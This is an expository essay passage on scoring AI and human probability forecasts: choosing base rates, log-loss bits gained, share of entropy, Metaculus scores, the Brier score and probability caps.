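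An evaluator who wants to publish the split can reduce these problems by setting the groups before the outcomes are known. The evaluator can also use isotonic regression, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado mention as a more stable alternative to choosing bins. It merges neighboring groups until the share of true statements never falls as the stated probability rises. It can still overfit, so the evaluator should fit it on one part of the data and measure the loss from miscalibration on another.

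## Choosing the base rate

Model A's gain of 0.153 bits depends on the assumption that the evaluators knew the 20% base rate beforehand. Usually evaluators don't know the rate and have to choose one. They could use 50% for every statement, use the rate at which similar statements came true in the past, or wait for the outcomes and use the share of the test set that was true. They could also set a separate rate for each class of statement, or use other forecasters' probabilities instead of a base rate.

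The choice of base rate can matter more than the quality of the model. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for AI forecasts aimed at small farmers. In its hypothetical example, an agency must choose between a supplier that claims a 5% improvement over a baseline and one that claims 30%. The agency picks the 30%, unaware that the 5% was measured against a very strong baseline and the 30% against a badly built one, on data used to train the model.

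### Free bits from a wrong rate

If the true rate is p and the baseline is b, the error in the baseline adds D(p‖b) bits to the baseline's loss, and so to every model's gain, whatever probabilities the model states. These are *free bits*. With a true rate of 20%, a 50% baseline adds 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 free bits per statement, and a 5% baseline adds 0.2 × log₂(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 × log₂(0.80/0.95) = 0.202.

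| Baseline | Free bits | Model A's gain | Model B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.431 | 0.244 |
| 5% | 0.202 | 0.354 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.064 | 0.217 | 0.029 |
| 20% (correct) | 0 | 0.153 | −0.035 |

Model B does worse than the correct base rate but beats the other three baselines. Model A is 0.187 bits ahead of Model B in every row, so a wrong baseline doesn't change which model is better, but it can make a model that does worse than the correct base rate look skillful.

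The base rate doesn't have to be exact, because the bits gained from a small error in it grow roughly with the square of the error. If the true rate is 20%, always stating 20% gains an average of only 0.013 bits per statement over a baseline of 15%, and only 0.010 over a baseline of 25%.

A base rate of 50% needs no data, and nobody can adjust it to make a model look good. It is also correct for some statements, such as those about whether Heathrow would be warmer or colder than average. Metaculus uses it for the Baseline score, which on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (log₂ P + 1), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On a multiple-choice question, the baseline splits the probability evenly among the options, and Metaculus rescales the result so that a perfect forecast still earns +100. With eight options, a point is therefore worth 0.03 bits, compared with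 0.01 on a yes-or-no question.

Metaculus admits that this flat baseline is "pretty easy to beat", and wanted a score that users could reliably raise with time and effort. That is a sensible way to encourage volunteers, but it makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of skill. If 29% of a set of questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 29% to all of them averages +13, which matches the site's average score on yes-or-no questions.

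An evaluator could choose an even weaker baseline, such as random guessing. Picking each probability at random between 0 and 100% gives an expected loss of 1.44 bits per statement, whatever the base rate, so even Model B beats it by almost 0.7 bits. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) conclude that skill has no unique absolute benchmark, because different unskilled forecasts get different scores. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled one. For log loss, that is a constant probability equal to the true base rate, which is a good reason to use an estimate of the base rate as the baseline instead of 50%.

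### Past frequencies and hindsight

A past frequency the evaluator fixes in advance is a fair baseline, because anyone could have used it when the model made its forecasts. It can still differ from the true rate. Even if the true rate hasn't changed, a frequency from m independent past statements scores about 0.72/m bits per forecast worse on average than the true rate would, or 0.007 bits for 100 past statements.

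A change in the rate can cause a much larger loss. If 5% of such statements used to be true and 20% are now, using the past frequency loses an average of 0.202 bits per statement, however long the record is. Aitken and colleagues note that past rates may need adjusting for trends, and they recommend checking that the baseline itself is calibrated. If it isn't, either the baseline is unsuitable or the sample is too small.

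A short record may contain no true statements. The past frequency is then 0%, and the baseline's loss becomes infinite if a later statement comes true. Roulston and Smith had a similar problem with the Heathrow forecasts, since all 51 simulations could agree. They added a fictitious simulation and split it equally between the two outcomes. With a record of ten false statements, the same method gives a base rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

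The share of true statements in the test set needs no past record, and it can't be out of date. Its fault is hindsight. On any set of outcomes, the constant probability with the lowest loss is the share f that turned out true, so even the true base rate p does worse, by D(f‖p). When f is close to p, this is approximately

D(f‖p) ≈ (f − p)² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2).

If the n statements are independent, (f − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n. The p(1 − p) then cancels, leaving 1/(2n ln 2), or about 0.72/n bits per statement. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves the equivalent result that the entropy calculated from a sample's frequencies is, on average, too low by this amount.

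Calculating the base rate from the test statements themselves lowers every model's gain by about 0.007 bits when there are 100 statements and 0.036 bits when there are 20. The 1.8% base rate for Finley's tornadoes also came from the record being scored, but with 2,803 forecasts this lowers the gain by only 0.0003 bits. These figures come from an approximation that fails when true statements are very rare. If none of the test statements is true, the base rate is 0%, the baseline's loss is zero, and no model can beat it.

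Jolliffe and Stephenson also object that a skill score based on the test-set frequency is proper only in very large samples. Their objection applies to scores that divide by the baseline's score. Bits gained are instead the baseline's loss minus the model's loss. The baseline's loss doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so honest probabilities still give the best expected result.

The test-set frequency is a good default for a few hundred statements of one kind, because its error is small and known, and never favors the model. If the set is small or has few true statements, a past frequency is safer, provided a relevant record exists.

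### Pooling different kinds of statement

Both methods can go badly wrong when one rate covers statements of very different kinds. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting datasets typically mix questions with nearly even odds, such as who will win a US presidential election, with questions about rare events, such as an earthquake above magnitude 9.3.

Suppose a test set contains 100 statements of a kind that is true 5% of the time and 100 of a kind that is true half the time. The pooled rate is 27.5%, and its entropy is 0.849 bits. A model that uses only the kind of statement gives 5% to every statement of the first kind and 50% to every statement of the second. Its average loss is (0.286 + 1)/2 = 0.643 bits, so it gains 0.205 bits over the pooled rate. That is more than Model A gained, but the gain falls to zero if each kind has its own base rate, because the model doesn't distinguish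 between statements of the same kind.

Using the pooled rate would add the same 0.205 bits to any other model's gain over the separate rates. Whether a model should get credit for those bits depends on how hard it is to tell which kind of statement is which. Anyone can see that a question about a record earthquake concerns a rare event, so a model should get no credit for recognizing that. But if the statements concern machine parts, and it takes expertise to tell which parts came from a faulty batch, the pooled rate is the fairer baseline.

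Weather forecasters found the same fault in their own scores. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw at random from each island's usual range of temperatures. One island is warmer, and the forecasts give the probability of a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and calculated three common skill scores from the pooled data. All three should have been zero, but they rose steadily as the difference between the islands' climates grew.

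None of the three was the log score, but the error is easy to reproduce in bits. If one island's average temperature is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one standard deviation below, the event happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. A forecaster who states each island's figure every day gains 0.37 bits over the pooled rate of 50%. The European simulations used real skill to gain the same amount at Heathrow in forecasts up to three days ahead.

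The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at points across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes-or-no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group and averaged the scores, the result was about 0.28.

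Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, or choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. The Heathrow forecasts took the second approach, since "above average for the time of year" is about equally likely in January and July. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast of the base rates scores zero before trusting any other result. To run this check on bits gained, the evaluator can score the base rate for each kind of event as if it were a model's forecast. Any gain beyond what chance would explain consists of free bits, which a model could earn from the base rates alone.

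Separate base rates don't give each kind of statement equal weight in the average. In a second simulation, forecasts were useless on one island and good on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both, the combined threat score was 0.193, close to halfway between the islands' separate scores. When the event was about eleven times as common on the island with good forecasts, the combined score was 0.499, close to the 0.533 for that island alone. Bits gained have a similar imbalance. A perfect model can gain an average of 1 bit per statement on the kind that is true half the time, but only 0.286 bits on the rarer kind. An evaluator should publish the gain for each kind as well as the average.

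Dividing the statements into ever smaller classes would be a mistake. If each of k classes gets its own test-set frequency, hindsight gives the baseline an advantage of about 0.72k/n bits per statement, where n is the number of statements. For 200 statements, that is 0.007 bits with two classes and 0.072 with twenty. If every statement is its own class, the baseline matches every outcome exactly.

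Subtracting the expected hindsight works only when the classes are large. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests a similar correction on estimates of how much information groups of data points carry about their labels. With fewer than one group per 20 data points, the correction reduced the average estimate from 1.439 bits to 1.325. With more than six groups per 20, it reduced the average from 2.586 bits to −1.153, even though the true value can't be negative.

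### Other forecasters as the baseline

A model can beat a fair base rate and still be worse than models that are already available. Aitken and colleagues imagine a startup whose rain forecasts are 30% better than a baseline of past weather. A government official pays millions for them, unaware that free, open-source models are 45% better than the same baseline. They argue that a company selling a private model should have to show that it beats the free ones.

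Existing forecasts can be hard to beat, even when submitting them takes no effort. Near the end of the first football forecasting tournament in MacKay's department, the head of department was in second place. He had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds.

Metaculus's Peer score uses the other forecasters on the same question as the baseline. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of theirs, multiplied by 100. An equivalent formula is 100 × ln(P/G), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave it. For three forecasters on a question that resolves "yes", the two scores are:

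| Probability of "yes" | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | +49 |
| 60% | +26 | +6 |
| 40% | −32 | −55 |

The Peer scores on each question always add up to zero. If everyone finds a question easy, nobody gains much from it, so the Peer score compensates for difficulty, unlike the Baseline score. Metaculus therefore considers the Peer score a natural way to compare people who answered different questions.

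The Peer score uses natural logarithms, so one bit is worth 69 Peer points but 100 Baseline points. Metaculus now lists the highest possible Peer score on a yes-or-no question as +691. An older version of the page gave +996, which is the same limit in hundredths of a bit.

A positive Peer score means a forecaster scored above the others' average, which is easier than beating their combined forecast. Metaculus combines forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This median usually has a positive Peer score, because combining forecasts cancels some of their errors. The earlier Relative score used the Community Prediction as the baseline. Most forecasters scored below zero and many found that demoralizing, so Metaculus replaced it.

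The human crowd's forecast is a harder baseline than the base rate, and it suits AI models better. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may have seen human forecasts in its training data or through a search engine. If it copies them, it can gain a lot over the base rate without any forecasting ability of its own. They propose that ambitious tests measure the model's edge over the human crowd. A model that only copies the crowd then gains nothing, so the evaluator can even show it past market prices. The evaluator needs to record the crowd's and the model's probabilities at the same time, since a later crowd forecast would reflect more news.

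The crowd baseline exists only where enough people have made forecasts, and its strength depends on who they are. A gain of 0.05 bits over a handful of casual users means much less than the same gain over professionals. The gain over the base rate still helps show how much of the uncertainty the crowd had already removed.

### When several base rates are defensible

A statement belongs to many classes, and the share of true statements differs between classes. This is the *reference-class problem*. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is never a clearly correct class and that analysts choose one by intuition.

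The choice of base rate matters more when the candidate rates differ more. For car accidents, the essay suggests that risk estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past data are used. A difference of that size hardly affects a score. If the true rate is 5%, a baseline of 6% scores only 0.001 bits worse on average than a baseline of 5%.

Choosing a base rate is harder for political events. The essay quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done by 2015. Tetlock says one could treat an exit as a case of failed negotiations, of states withdrawing from international agreements, or of forced currency conversions. Suppose these classes had base rates of 30%, 10% and 2%, and a model gave an exit a 5% probability. Greece stayed, so the model gained 0.44 bits over the 30% base rate and 0.08 bits over the 10% base rate, but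 lost 0.04 bits against the 2% base rate.

People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. The essay argues that we can't learn anything from these about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. It also criticizes relying on track records, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something so different.

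Once 100 statements of a new kind have resolved, the test-set frequency estimates their overall rate well enough, whatever the evaluator believed beforehand, but the evaluator still has to decide how to divide the statements into classes. In the conclave example, a forecaster gained 0.035 bits over a baseline of 1% per cardinal by giving 10% to each of five front-runners. Suppose past conclaves showed that one of the top five favorites wins half the time. A baseline with separate rates for favorites and outsiders would then also give each front-runner 10%, and almost all of the gain would disappear. Both baselines are defensible, but the forecaster gets credit for knowing who the favorites are only under the 1% baseline.

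The best response is to report the gain under each defensible baseline. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a test for climate models, takes a similar approach. Its headline score compares each model with the median model of an international collection, and it reports two simpler baselines on the same scale. One of these repeats the monthly averages for 1985 to 2014, and a model that scores below it has shown no skill.

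An evaluator of AI probabilities could likewise name one headline baseline before the outcomes are known and list the others beside it. Choosing afterwards would make it too easy to pick the baseline that gives the model the most bits. If a model gains against every defensible baseline, the conclusion that it has some skill doesn't depend on the choice of reference class. If it gains against only some of them, as Model B does, the evaluator should say which ones.

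The evaluator should also publish the model's average log loss in each class, along with the number of statements and the share f that were true. A reader who prefers a different base rate b can then compute the baseline's average loss in that class, −f log₂ b − (1 − f) log₂(1 − b), and subtract the model's loss to get the average bits gained.

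## Comparing results from different sets of statements

The most a model can gain over a correct base rate is the entropy of that base rate, which is 1 bit per statement if half of the statements are true and 0.081 bits if only 1% are. A gain of 0.05 bits per statement is therefore modest in the first case, at 5% of the maximum, and impressive in the second, at 62%.

The usual remedy is to divide. The *share of entropy* is the bits gained divided by the base-rate entropy, or equivalently

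share = 1 − (model's average log loss) / (base-rate entropy).

A model that always states the base rate scores 0%, and a model that gives 100% probability to every actual outcome scores 100%. A model that does worse than the base rate scores below zero, with no lower limit.

| Forecasts | Bits gained | Base-rate entropy | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.153 | 0.722 | 21% |
| Model B | −0.035 | 0.722 | −5% |
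| Finley's tornado forecasts | 0.032 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Heathrow temperatures, up to three days ahead | 0.37 | 1 | 37% |

Model A gained almost five times as many bits per statement as Sergeant Finley, but Finley has the larger share. Neither result shows which of them was the better forecaster.

### The same ratio under other names

Weather forecasters call this kind of ratio a *skill score*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give its general form, for any score, as the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement an ideal forecast would have made. With log loss, an ideal forecast has a loss of zero, so the divisor is the reference forecast's loss.

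Statisticians call the ratio McFadden's pseudo-R-squared. They define it as 1 minus the ratio of a fitted model's log-likelihood to the log-likelihood of a model that contains only a constant. A log-likelihood is minus the total log loss in natural logarithms, and the units cancel, so this formula gives the same result. However, statisticians usually calculate it on the data they used to fit the model. A model tends to fit that data better than new data, so the result will tend to be lower on new statements.

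Engineers who predict clicks on advertisements use the name "relative information gain", and speech researchers use "normalized cross-entropy". *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains how the agency applies it to programs that transcribe speech. Each program gives every word it transcribes a probability of being correct, and the base rate is the share of those words that were correct.

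Each program therefore has its own base rate and its own set of statements. If one program gets 95% of its words right and another gets 80%, their base-rate entropies are 0.286 and 0.722 bits. If each gains 0.1 bits per word, that gain is 35% of the first program's entropy and 14% of the second's. It isn't obvious whether the first program is better at detecting its own errors or has fewer to detect. The same difficulty arises with language models that rate their own answers, because different models give different answers.

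### How far the share corrects for the base rate

Model A's record provides a test of the remedy. Model A gave its higher probability to 12 of the 20 true statements (60%) and to 8 of the 80 false ones (10%). Suppose it keeps those two rates on other test sets, so that it is equally good at telling true statements from false ones, and adjusts its probabilities to stay perfectly calibrated.

| Base rate | Base-rate entropy | Bits gained | Share of entropy |
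|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.214 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.153 | 21% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.049 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.011 | 13% |

The bits gained fall by a factor of twenty between the top and bottom rows, while the share falls by less than half. Dividing removes most of the effect of the base rate in this example, but a reader who saw only the shares would still think the model had become worse.

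The correction can fail completely if the model doesn't adjust. If Model A kept stating 60% and 10% in a test set where half of the statements were true, its share would drop from 21% to −2%. In *Predictive Model Performance*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2013) found a similar drop when they scored one click-prediction model for Microsoft's Bing search engine on data with different click rates. The model's share of entropy fell as the click rate rose. The researchers advise using the ratio only to compare models tested on the same data, and add that a single value is little help in judging a model because it depends so heavily on the data.

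Shares can be averaged in two ways, and the results can differ. Suppose again that a test set mixes 100 statements with a base rate of 50% and 100 with a base rate of 5%. A model that gains no bits on the first kind and all the available bits on the second has shares of 0% and 100%, which average 50%. Dividing the total bits gained by the total entropy gives 22%, because the second kind accounts for only 22% of the entropy. Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the separate ratios, as this may be closer to what forecasters expect, but they warn that outliers may distort such an average. Classes with a low base rate are the most likely source of outliers. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 100 statements with a base rate of 1%, its share is 16% if none of them is true and −25% if one is.

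### Objections to dividing

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that forecasters should report the difference between two scores instead of the ratio. The paper's three objections to the ratio apply to the share of entropy to different degrees.

One problem is that even the best forecaster often can't reach 100%. Nobody can measure today's weather exactly, and in a chaotic atmosphere small measurement errors grow, so even a flawless model of the atmosphere could offer only probabilities. If 60% and 10% are the real probabilities of Model A's statements, Model A is already as good as any forecaster can be, and readers would be wrong to conclude from its 21% that it has a lot left to gain. The right divisor would be the improvement made by a forecaster who knew the real probabilities, but as Wheatcroft points out, nobody expects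 to know what that forecaster would score.

Another objection is that the ratio is biased in small samples. Wheatcroft showed this with a simulation of two equally skilled forecasters. For each statement, the computer draws two probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and gives one to each forecaster. It then picks one of the two by a fair coin toss and makes the statement true with that probability. Each forecaster is thus equally likely to hold the real probability, so over an infinite number of statements both the difference between their scores and the ratio would be zero. Wheatcroft repeated this many times for samples of various sizes and averaged the results. The difference had no apparent bias, but the ratio favored whichever forecaster served as the reference, for both log loss and squared error.

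The bias comes from the divisor, which is the reference forecaster's loss in the same sample. Dividing by this loss magnifies the reference's lead when it is lucky and its loss is low, and shrinks its deficit when it is unlucky and its loss is high. For log loss in this simulation, the bias is approximately −1.3/N by a standard approximation, where N is the number of statements. This is about −7 percentage points with 20 statements and −1.3 with 100. Wheatcroft also works out an exact case for squared error. When two equally good forecasters make independent, normally distributed errors, the expected ratio is −2/(N − 2), or −20% with 12 forecasts. The bias is therefore a minor problem with a few hundred statements.

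The last objection seems to me the one that matters most in practice, so it is worth putting in numbers.

A gain in bits can be converted directly into how much more probability a model gave the actual outcomes than the base rate did. Model A's 0.153 bits mean 11% more, as a geometric average. Converting a share of 21% also requires the entropy, because that share corresponds to 16% more probability at a base rate of 50% but only 1.2% more at a base rate of 1%. Wheatcroft contrasts such shares with percentage reductions in errors measured as distances. If a forecaster's average error falls from 4 degrees to 3, "25% better" has an obvious meaning, but gaining a quarter of the available bits does not bring a quarter of the available benefit.

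Dividing can also reward a model for stating a probability other than its actual estimate. Suppose the outcomes of nine statements out of ten, one true and eight false, are already available to a model, and its actual estimate for the tenth is 50%. If the tenth is true, two of the ten are true and the evaluator divides by 0.722 bits. If it is false, the evaluator divides by 0.469 bits. A loss therefore counts 1.54 times as much when the tenth statement is false, and the model gets the best expected share by stating 39% instead of 50%.

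Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, even when the underlying score is proper. They also report that the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, for squared error, that the benefit of reporting probabilities different from one's actual beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The benefit also shrinks in the example. With 99 known statements, 19 of them true, the best answer for the hundredth is 49.3%.

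Subtracting the baseline's loss creates no such incentive. Dividing by a constant is also safe, because MacKay notes that a linear function of a proper score is still proper. An evaluator who wants a share can therefore fix the base rate in advance and divide by its entropy, which also removes the bias that comes from a random divisor. A perfect model's share may then not be exactly 100%. If the evaluator fixed 20% and 25 of 100 statements turned out true, it would be 114%.

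The ratio of the gain to the entropy shows how close a model came to the maximum possible gain. Without that context, a reader may wrongly dismiss a gain of 0.05 bits at a base rate of 1%, where no rival could gain more than another 0.031 bits. This is a good argument for reporting the entropy but a weaker one for dividing by it, because readers can calculate the ratio from the gain and the entropy but can't recover the gain from the ratio alone.

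### When the questions become harder

Results from two test sets with the same base rate can still be hard to compare, because the statements in one set may be much more predictable than those in the other. For example, two sets with a base rate of 50% both have a base-rate entropy of 1 bit. If every statement in the first set has a real probability of 50%, even a forecaster who knows this gains nothing. If half of the statements in the second set have a real probability of 95% and the rest 5%, a forecaster who knows which are which gains an average of 0.71 bits per statement.

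Metaculus's tournaments for AI bots changed in this way in 2024. In the third quarter, the combined forecast of the leading bots averaged a Baseline score of 62, or 0.62 bits over a baseline of 50%. In the fourth quarter, the best bot scored 29. The organizers had deliberately asked more questions that seemed uncertain. They believed the bots had improved, so they attributed the fall to the questions.

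The share of entropy would not have corrected for this. About a third of Metaculus questions usually resolve "yes". If that was true in both quarters, the base-rate entropy was 0.918 bits each time, and the bots' share of it fell from about 59% to 23%.

Comparing the bots with people who answered the same questions gave a different result. The bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter and 8.9 in the fourth, or about 0.16 and 0.13 bits per question. This is better evidence about the bots than the Baseline scores are, but it doesn't establish that they improved. The change was small enough to be due to chance. Harder questions can also narrow the gap by themselves, because the professionals' extra knowledge helps them less, as in a set of fair coin tosses, where everyone who answered 50% would tie.

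MacKay concludes that there is "no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments" whose events have different frequencies. The argument compares squared-error scores in two places, one where it rains on half of all days and one where it rains on a tenth. Dividing by each place's baseline score gives the baseline forecast the same score in both places, but it also rescales the penalty for every mistake. The same happens with log loss. Overstating the chance of rain by five percentage points adds 0.007 bits to the expected loss when the real chance is 50% and 0.016 bits when it is 10%. Dividing by the entropy turns these penalties into 0.7% and 3.4%, which increases the ratio between them from about two to nearly five.

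MacKay's conclusion holds for rankings. An evaluator can still say that a model beat the base rate on both sets, or run one reference model on both to see whether the second set was harder for it. But neither shows which of two models is better if they answered different statements.

To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same statements, or score them only on the statements that both answered, and compare the bits gained. The evaluator can then use a paired test to check whether the difference exceeds chance. For each test set, the evaluator should publish the bits gained alongside the base-rate entropy, as in "0.153 of 0.722 bits".

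## Probabilities near 0 and 1

If a model gives a probability of 0 even once to something that happens, its log loss is infinite, however good its other probabilities are. This is the most disputed property of the log score.

### The infinite penalty

Defenders of the penalty argue that it fits the mistake. MacKay points out that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't keep betting. In Roulston and Smith's compression example, the best code has no message for an outcome given zero probability, so the sender cannot report it. They advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities. This advice is known as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

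The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats assigning zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". He also thought the score was too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. There is usually no good theoretical reason to state 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice can decide which of two theories scores better.

McCutcheon replies in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the penalty is manageable for any probability above zero. A forecaster who gives an outcome a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits if it happens. Such a large penalty is also rare. Suppose a tossed coin has a true chance of 10⁻⁵ that it will land on its edge or fly out of sight. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10⁻¹⁰ loses an average of only 0.00015 bits per toss.

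McCutcheon is right about the average, but the loss comes all at once. In 1,000 tosses there is about a 1% chance that the coin does something odd. If it does, the forecaster who said 10⁻¹⁰ loses 33 bits on one toss, about 17 more than a forecaster who said 10⁻⁵. That difference is larger than Model A's total gain over 100 statements. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that a few observations can have too much influence on log-based comparisons of earthquake models. Mistakenly recording a false statement as true can have the same effect.

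### What an extra zero costs

Lowering a probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the score by log₂(0.01/0.001) = 3.32 bits if the event happens and raises it by log₂(0.999/0.99) = 0.013 bits if it doesn't. It therefore takes about 254 non-events to offset one event.

| Change in probability | Cost if the event happens (bits) | Saving if it doesn't (bits) | Non-events that repay one miss | Worthwhile if the real chance is below |
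|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 3.32 | 0.138 | 24 | 4.0% |
| 1% to 0.1% | 3.32 | 0.0131 | 254 | 0.39% |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 3.32 | 0.0013 | 2,557 | 0.039% |

Each extra zero after the decimal point loses the same 3.32 bits if the event happens, but if it doesn't, the zero gains only about a tenth as much as the one before. A model should therefore lean towards the higher figure when the real chance is uncertain. If that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, the best answer is the average, 0.55%.

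### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1, so no penalty is infinite. Like the log score, the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that stating the real probability gives the best expected score. But the two scores can rank two wrong answers differently.

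Roulston and Smith give an example in which the real probability is 25%:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.228 | 1.136 |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.811 |
| 47.5% | 0.238 | 0.966 |

If the true probability is 25%, a forecast of 5% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 47.5%, because 5% is 20 points from the true probability and 47.5% is 22.5 points away. The log score ranks 47.5% higher. Roulston and Smith add that a bookmaker who set odds from the forecast with the better Brier score could expect to lose money to a gambler who bet using the other forecast. In this case, the gambler's money would grow by an average of 0.17 bits, or about 12.5%, per bet.

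The expected Brier score depends only on the size of a forecast's error, while the expected log score also depends on its direction. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that when two forecasts are equally far from the truth on opposite sides, the less confident one gets the better expected log score. For example, if the real chance is 10%, stating 5% adds 0.030 bits to the expected log loss and stating 15% adds 0.016, but both add the same amount to the expected Brier score.

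The disagreement is most striking for rare events. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives an example in which the real chance is 10% and the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens one time in ten. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that, for any real chance below 50%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above every forecast more than twice the real chance. In their example, the real chance is 0.1%, similar to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. At that chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than one of 0.21%.

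Skill at predicting rare events also improves the Brier score only a little. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. The first forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but states the base rate on the others. The second states the base rate on the 5% questions but improves the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's overall improvement is more than twice as large as the first's. Their gains in bits are nearly equal. Averaged over all 100 questions, the first gains 0.143 bits per question, and the second gains 0.156 if it is calibrated and equally confident on every 50% question.

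McCutcheon's objection to the Brier score applies to ordinary probabilities too. One forecaster gives rain a 50% chance in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it one in three in New York and 80% in Tokyo. It rains in both cities. The second forecaster has the better Brier score if we score the cities separately and add the results, but the first does if we treat the day as one event with four possible outcomes. With either method, the log loss is 2 bits for the first forecaster and 1.91 for the second.

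### Whose decisions each score represents

Jewson wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score, but whether 5% or 47.5% is the worse forecast depends on how people use it. Roulston and Smith explain this with the decision whether to grit roads. Gritting costs C, and a freeze on ungritted roads causes a loss L. A town should grit when the probability of a freeze is at least C/L, its *cost-loss ratio*. If gritting costs $1,000 and an ungritted freeze costs $100,000, the ratio is 1%.

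A wrong forecast harms only the towns whose ratio lies between the forecast and the real probability, because the others would make the same choice with the right forecast. When the real chance of a freeze is 25%, a forecast of 5% leads towns with ratios between 5% and 25% not to grit their roads when they should. A forecast of 47.5% leads towns with ratios between 25% and 47.5% to grit when they shouldn't. The number of towns at each ratio determines which forecast does more harm.

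Let u(a) be the density of towns with ratio a, and let p be the real probability. Raising the forecast slightly from f changes only the decisions of towns with ratios close to f. They start to grit, which costs them f and saves them an expected p, both measured as a share of L. The towns' average loss therefore changes at the rate

u(f) × (f − p).

The expected Brier score changes at a rate proportional to f − p, which corresponds to a constant u, so it weights all cost-loss ratios equally. The expected log loss changes at a rate proportional to (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which corresponds to u(a) proportional to 1/(a(1 − a)), so it gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1. A ratio of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as a ratio of 50%, and a ratio of 0.1% gets about 250 times as much.

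These weights also explain the infinite penalty. Every town that follows a forecast of 0 does nothing, even one that could prevent a ruinous loss for almost no money, and the log score's weights grow without limit as the ratio approaches 0. Roulston and Smith exclude a ratio of exactly 0, because a town that could grit for free would always do so and wouldn't need a forecast.

The log score is therefore the better choice when a precaution costs far less than the loss it could prevent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. If every user's ratio of cost to loss is between 20% and 80%, the Brier score fits their needs better.

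### Caps

A *cap* limits how close to 0 or 1 a scored probability may be. With Metaculus' caps of 0.1% and 99.9%, no forecast on a yes-or-no question can lose more than 9.97 bits. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores the probabilities that AI agents give to their own success. It uses a cap of one in a million, which allows a loss of up to 19.9 bits. Caps also limit the loss from a wrongly recorded outcome.

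An evaluator who caps probabilities should cap the whole forecast, not just the probability of the outcome that occurred. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026), which describes a method for training language models to forecast, proves that capping only the latter makes the log score improper. Suppose the cap raises any probability below 0.1% to 0.1%, and an event has a real chance of 0.05%. If the event happens, forecasts of 0 and 0.05% both lose 9.97 bits. If it doesn't, the forecast of 0 loses nothing, while the honest forecast of 0.05% loses 0.0007 bits. Under this cap, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than an honest one whenever the real chance is below about 0.27%.

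The evaluator can prevent this by raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it. The two models then get the same score whether or not the event happens. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because a model whose estimate is 0.05% gets the same score if it states 0%.

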